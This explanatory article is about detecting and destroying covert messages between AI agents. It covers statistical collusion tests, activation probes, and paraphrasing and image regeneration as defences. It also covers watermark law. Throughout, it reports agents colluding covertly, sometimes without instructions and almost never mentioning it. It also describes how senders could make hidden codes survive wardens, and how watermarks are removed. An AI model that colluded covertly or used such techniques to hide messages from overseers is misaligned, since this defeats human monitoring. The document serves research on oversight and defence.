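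An overseer may be unable to run the receiver, for instance if it belongs to another company. For such cases, Ghanem proposes testing the behaviour of whole groups of agents. Suppose one agent posts a chart before each of 40 auctions, blue 20 times and green 20 times. A rival drops out of 18 of the 20 auctions that follow a blue chart and 2 of the 20 that follow a green one. To check whether this could be chance, the overseer shuffles the colours among the auctions many times. A split at least as strong in that direction would come up about once in four million shuffles.

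A test like this can work even if the pictures look normal. But someone has to think to check the colour, or use software that searches many features, and each extra feature raises the risk of finding a link by coincidence. A strong link can also have an innocent explanation, such as both agents reacting to the same market news.

Ghanem's detector combines statistics of this kind with message timing, patterns of tool use, and unusual wording. It has no reported results yet, because its result tables all contain placeholders. If messages are independent and the overseer sees only a quarter of them, the theoretical bound on how far any test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate falls by half. Agents could also spread a message over several sessions, which tests of single sessions would largely miss.

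### Looking inside the models

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that appear when an agent is colluding.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and signalled to a partner through ordinary table talk. On each of four open models, the best method of combining the agents' probe scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. No single method was best for every model and task, so an overseer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

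Models that read only the players' conversation were poor at detecting collusion. Claude Sonnet detected it in 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committee discussions. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. A model told to look for codes in pictures might similarly flag pictures that contain none.

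The probes were less reliable on other new scenarios. Their success carried over only partly to other researchers' experiments in which agents had started colluding without instructions. In one of those experiments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so an overseer reading the transcripts would have found almost no evidence of it.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) object in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that every colluding agent in the earlier tests had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. They added agents that received the same instructions but refused. The published type of probe could not distinguish these refusers from the colluders (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with the refusers as honest examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the instructions were removed from the agents' context.

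Some information about the agents' decisions did remain. When Mohsin and Rahman gave all agents the same prompt and let each one choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices reached an AUC of 0.73. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If collusion were as rare as the messages in the million-image example, only about one alarm in 220 would be real.

They also gave some agents the goal of colluding through training rather than in a prompt. Probes trained on agents that had been told to collude detected these agents with an AUC of 0.995. This suggests that probes might detect collusion that arises in training, although they may have picked up some other trace of that training.

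These experiments all used text, so they do not show how well probes would detect a message in a picture. Overseers also need access to the models' internals to use probes, which companies have for their own models but normally not for other companies' agents.

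## Removing hidden messages by paraphrasing or re-encoding

An active warden can stop a hidden message without finding it. The warden alters every picture, hoping to break any message while keeping the picture useful. Because the warden flags nothing, there are no false alarms to investigate. The approach also works on messages that no test can detect, because the proofs of perfect hiding apply only when the image arrives unchanged.

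The drawback is that every innocent picture gets altered too, and the warden never finds out whether any of them carried a message.

### Paraphrasing text

Researchers have tested this defence most directly on text. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, worried that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in its choice of words and read them back later. They first showed that doing this could improve a model's answers. They trained GPT-3.5 to open its answers with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for a US election year the model needed to work out a user's politics. Its answers then matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly, even though a choice among 18 sentences conveys only about 4.2 bits.

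They then built the strongest hiding schemes they could. Some shifted the probabilities of words, as text watermarks do. In others, they told GPT-4 to put the message in an invented acronym or to mention an age that stood for it. GPT-3.5 reworded each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. Before the rewording, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterward, almost all carried fewer than two bits, or about three bits per kilobyte of text.

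The paraphraser was deliberately weaker than the sender, because a model that recognised the code might preserve it. Paraphrasing reduced quality only slightly on maths questions, but on open-ended questions it lowered the answers' score against a reference by 8%. It added about 5% to the price of using GPT-4 and about 50% to the waiting time.

A weak paraphraser also can't replace content that it is unable to produce or understand. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a program that contains a large prime number. Even if the paraphraser flags the choice of prime as a possible message, it may be unable to generate another one. It may also be unable to determine whether swapping two function calls is safe.

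Paraphrasing assumes that the hidden content is not part of the text's meaning. If it is, a faithful paraphraser preserves it, as in the earlier example of an agent that reports on three jobs in an order of its choosing. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested the assumption on four recent open models. In all eight comparisons, messages carried by the content of a model's reasoning survived rewording more often than messages carried by keywords. On science questions, 89% to 99% of the content messages arrived intact, compared with 76% to 90% of the keyword messages.

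Both figures suggest that paraphrasing is a weak defence, but the test favoured the sender because each message was only about four to six bits long and the paraphraser was the same model as the sender. Only 20% to 41% of the content messages got through when the paraphraser knew which feature of the reasoning carried the message, but a warden would first have to guess that feature. Mathew and colleagues also found that paraphrasing was not fully effective.

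Rewording can also test whether a model is using hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt note that if a model relied on such information in its reasoning, changing the words should make its answers worse. Earlier work had found no such effect on maths and logic problems, so the models of 2023 were probably not hiding reasoning there. An overseer could run the same test on images by re-encoding them in a way that shouldn't affect the receiving agent's task, then checking whether the agent does worse.

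### How much of a message is left

A damaged message may still be recoverable. The Shannon formula used earlier for SteganoGAN, 1 − H(p), gives the share of the capacity that remains when each bit flips with probability p, where H is the binary entropy, a measure of the receiver's uncertainty about each bit. Of 1,000 bits, about 500 remain usable when p is 0.11, 189 when it is 0.25 and 29 when it is 0.4. The capacity reaches zero only when p is 0.5.

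Low bit accuracy doesn't prove that a message is gone. When p is 0.4, the decoder gets 60% of the bits right, which looks close to guessing, but Alice can send each bit 101 times and Bob can take a majority vote. The vote is wrong about 2% of the time, so 1,000 positions still deliver nine or ten fairly reliable bits. Better codes come closer to 29.

The warden has to do more damage when a message can be spread over more positions. Hiding data in the signs of Stable Diffusion's starting noise gives Alice 16,384 positions, so the warden has to raise the error rate to at least 48.5% to leave her fewer than ten usable bits. Even that may not be enough if the agents only need to agree on whether to raise a price, which takes one bit.

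Researchers often declare success at much lower error rates. In a test on sound files, *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) counts a message as destroyed once more than 20% of its bits are wrong. An error rate of 20% still leaves 28% of the capacity. The measured error rates were much higher, at 44% to 49%, which leave about 1% or less.

### Compression, resizing and noise

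The mildest treatments change fine detail but keep the layout. This is enough to destroy messages hidden in the last binary digits of pixel values, in CycleGAN's faint texture, or in the starting noise of generators that work directly on pixels. Ullrich (2025), in *SVG Steganography*, notes that a sender can also hide a message by adding points to an SVG drawing without changing how it looks, but a screenshot removes them.

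Some hidden messages survive re-encoding. StegaStamp's messages survive printing and photographing, the sign method keeps 88% of its bits at JPEG quality 50, and the changes Ge-Wang and colleagues made to latents survived compression and screenshots. Ullrich shows a photograph that JPEG compression reduced from 130 to 23 kilobytes, but his claim that this would wipe out any hidden message is too broad.

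The warden can use a stronger treatment, but this degrades the picture before it destroys the sturdier messages. Robinette and colleagues hid one small picture inside another in three ways and tried four treatments. The table shows the correlation between the hidden picture and the one a decoder recovered after treatment, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The "adaptive network" fits the hidden picture to its cover, while the "universal network" creates a hidden pattern that works on any cover.

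| Treatment | Typical change to the image, in brightness levels | Last binary digits | Adaptive network | Universal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the pixels | 20–23 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Noise added to the image's frequencies | 16–18 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SUDS | 19–20 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| DM-SUDS | 12–15 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Both kinds of noise erased the last-digit message but left the networks' messages partly readable, even though the noise changed the picture more than DM-SUDS did.

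Shrinking an image can reveal text that isn't visible at full size, so a warden who resizes every image should check the resized version as well as the original.

### Regeneration by a generative model

SUDS and DM-SUDS, the other two treatments in the table, rebuild the picture instead of roughening it. In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from them. In their first experiments, the network reduced each image from 784 brightness values to 128 numbers. It was trained only on ordinary pictures, so it learned to preserve what they contain, and hidden messages mostly did not survive. SUDS has the advantage over trained detectors of needing no examples of hidden messages, but it blurred colour photographs.

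DM-SUDS, the successor, adds noise to the picture and has a diffusion model remove it. The model fills in natural-looking detail that depends little on the message. The noise matters more than the cleaning. With too little noise, the outline of a hidden boat was still recognisable, and with too much, the picture became blurry. When the team ran the cleaning step without adding noise, hidden pictures survived at some settings where the full process removed them.

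DM-SUDS also worked against PRIS, a hiding method built to withstand JPEG compression. The recovered picture had a correlation of 0.30 with the hidden one, exactly the limit the team had set for success. These experiments used images of at most 128 by 128 pixels, and correlation doesn't measure how many bits a sender could still get through with a code designed for the purpose. Speed is also a concern, because the larger images took about two seconds each, and a million of them would occupy one machine of the kind used for over three weeks.

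Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, explain why this kind of treatment works. Let Δ be the size of the change that a watermark makes to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The regenerating model converts the image into its own representation, which stretches or shrinks the change by a factor of at most L, and then noise with standard deviation σ goes on top. What matters is the ratio k = LΔ/σ. Any detector, however clever, then has a missed-detection rate of at least

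Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − P_FA) − k),

where P_FA is its false-alarm rate and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If k is 1 and the detector may flag 1% of unmarked pictures, it misses at least 91% of marked ones. The reconstruction that follows can't bring the mark back, because it has only the noisy version to work from.

The same quantities put a ceiling on a whole message. If Alice picks her cover without regard to the message, the regenerated picture can tell Bob at most

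k² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 k² bits,

whatever code they use. With k at 1 that is less than one bit. To get 100 bits through, Alice needs a k of about 12, so she has to change the picture much more, and the change becomes easier to see or detect. This is the old conflict between robustness and undetectability in another form. One weak point is L, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues concede that a mark aligned with changes to which the network is unusually sensitive would resist better.

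Their experiments fit the theory. On 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures, regeneration defeated three pixel-level watermarks more than 99% of the time. Defeating StegaStamp, whose changes are several times larger than the others', took heavy noise that visibly degraded the picture. A 32-bit mark counted as defeated if the decoder got fewer than 23 bits right. With 22 right, the formula for remaining capacity still gives about three usable bits.

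Tree-Ring, the watermark in a generator's starting noise, resisted regeneration. It shapes the whole picture from the beginning instead of altering a finished one, so the bound on small changes does not apply to it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) confirms that regeneration by ordinary diffusion models and compression networks removes pixel-level marks but fails against both StegaStamp and Tree-Ring. It also reports that the existing attack UnMarker and two new methods introduced in the paper remove all of these marks.

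Watermark designers have responded by trying to make marks that survive regeneration. *SERUM* (2026) describes a watermark for diffusion models that a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate still found in more than 99% of images after milder regeneration, about 90% after harsher kinds, and 58% in the harshest test. These figures measure only whether the watermark was detected, and a message of many bits would probably survive less often.

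Marks in generators that build a picture from tokens have survived removal less well so far. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) removed all three it tested, even without access to the generator. For a mark called ClusterMark, regeneration worked less well when it used the same tokeniser as the original generator, because the replacement tokens tended to fall into the same groups as the ones they replaced. A warden may therefore do better to regenerate images with a different model from the sender's.

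*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* adds that regeneration improves whenever generative models do, with no extra effort by the person using it. This makes watermarks easier to remove, but it also helps wardens remove hidden messages.

### Describing the picture and drawing it again

A warden can go further by having one model describe the picture in words and giving only that description to an image generator. Information from the old image can then reach the new one only through the text. If the warden also chooses the generator's starting noise, this removes every message in pixel values, latents or starting noise, including perfectly hidden ones.

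Replacing an image with a text description also limits how much hidden data can get through, even if the warden doesn't know the code. A description of 20 words from a vocabulary of 2,000 carries at most 20 × log₂ 2,000 ≈ 219 bits, and far fewer in practice, because it has to make sense and fit the picture. A person can read the description, and another model can paraphrase it.

The content of a picture survives paraphrasing. If Alice can choose among 16 animals, 8 settings and 4 times of day, she has 512 possible scenes, and a good description preserves all 9 bits of her choice. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) uses content in a similar way, but for an open purpose. The method samples several candidate pictures and ties its mark to the meaning of the one it releases. Its tests cover compression, geometric changes and generative changes, but not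 deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

The describing model is also a vulnerability. It may detect faint text that people miss and copy it into the description, where an overseer can at least see it. If the text is an instruction, the model may follow it.

This treatment loses more fidelity than any other here. The new picture shows a harbour at dusk, but it is a different harbour. That may be acceptable for a newsletter decoration, but not for a product photograph, a scanned contract or an X-ray. There appears to be no published test of this defence against covert messages, so any judgement of its strength rests on reasoning.

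### What happens to the star code

The letters in Fable's night sky are five units apart and can still be read after shifts of up to 2.5 units. Compression, ordinary noise and moderate resizing leave the message intact because they may blur a star but don't move it relative to the others.

The effect of regeneration is harder to predict, and nobody seems to have tested it. Stable Diffusion's latent has only four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so if a unit is a pixel, the difference between two letters is smaller than a block. A gentle regeneration could still keep each star in place, while a stronger one might shift or lose a few. The tall buildings in Fable's skylines would presumably survive better.

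A targeted treatment would move each star up or down by a random amount. Moving all the stars together would leave the message intact, because their relative heights stay the same. If each shift is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 units down and 10 units up, only a quarter of the stars stay within 2.5 units of their original height. About 30 of the 40 characters then come out wrong, while the sky looks as good as before to a viewer.

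But these shifts defeat only the code that Fable used. A sender who expects them can place the stars at seven heights, 20 units apart, which fit into the same range. No shift of less than 10 units can turn one of these heights into another. Each star now carries log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits instead of 4.75, so shifts that scrambled three quarters of the original characters reduce the capacity by only about two fifths. To remove the rest, the warden has to choose every height without reference to the original. Redrawing the image from a description such as "a starry sky over a lake" does this, unless the describing model lists the heights.

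Now suppose the shapes are bars in a sales chart. Their heights are the content, so shuffling them would falsify the figures. The warden can instead ask for the data and draw the chart with a standard program. The agent then no longer chooses the colours, order or fonts, though it still chooses which figures to report.

### Whether any mark can last

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand a determined attacker if two assumptions hold. This would be encouraging for wardens. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of a candidate output. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can lead, in a reasonable number of steps, from any good output to a typical one.

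The attack is a random walk that repeatedly changes the output and keeps each change that does not lower its quality. Marked outputs must be a small fraction of all good ones, or the detector would raise too many false alarms, so after enough steps the walk has almost certainly reached an unmarked one. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method. In the team's tests on text, the statistical signal of three watermarks fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, and GPT-4 judged the results only slightly worse than the originals. The attack also removed two image watermarks.

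Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions for text and found reasons to doubt both. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human verdicts. The walk removed watermarks 26% of the time, but the figure fell to about 10% when people checked whether the text had kept its quality.

They also tested whether repeated editing removes all trace of the original text. For each prompt, they took two texts and changed one of them up to 1,000 times. Language models could still tell which of the two it had come from in all 4,555 tests. A covert sender who chooses between two texts that the receiver knows would therefore still get one bit through.

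A warden is in a better position than these attackers. The random walk is designed for an attacker whose model is weaker than the one that wrote the text. As Harel-Canada and colleagues note, an attacker with an equally good model could ignore the marked output and produce a new one. A company that oversees its own agents often has such a model. The theorem also requires only equal quality, not equal meaning, so it helps the warden where any good picture will do. If the picture has to convey specific information, the warden must again decide what counts as its meaning.

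### Marks that the law requires

Re-encoding can damage legitimate watermarks as well as secret messages. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) cites several studies in which diffusion-based editing severely weakened watermarks, so even someone who only wants to retouch a picture may remove its watermark. A warden who thoroughly cleans every picture would routinely remove watermarks too.

This matters more now that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect, and to make the marks as robust as is technically feasible. Reports differ on when the duty began. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) and Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026) date it from 2 August 2026, but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content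 from today* gives 2 December. Both dates have now passed, and a transition period for systems already on the market would explain the difference.

The duty also covers text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark what Claude writes. If the mark is in the choice of words, a paraphraser between two agents could erase it along with any secret message.

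California's AI Transparency Act places similar requirements on large providers, including a hidden disclosure that is hard to remove. After an amendment in October 2025, it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. From January 2027, it was also due to ban large online platforms from knowingly removing provenance data that follows recognised standards. A platform that regenerated every upload to block covert messages could break that rule.

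It is less clear how Article 50 applies to a company that cleans pictures passing between its own agents. The cleaning tool may be a generative system whose output must be marked. The article exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies. Gentle regeneration might qualify for this exemption, but drawing a new picture from a description is very unlikely to.

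One practical answer is for the warden to read the required mark, clean the picture, and then add a new mark. The warden should not copy the old mark's contents into the new one, because a 128-bit identifier that passes through unchanged can carry a hidden message if the sending agent has any influence over it. It is safer for the warden to write its own identifier and keep a private record of which original it belongs to.

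Another approach is to establish origin without a hidden signal. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) describes a method that attributes a picture by how closely it resembles what the author's generation settings produce. In tests with two versions of Stable Diffusion, the method attributed every regenerated picture. It depends on the picture staying close to the original, so it would probably fail if the picture were redrawn from a text description.
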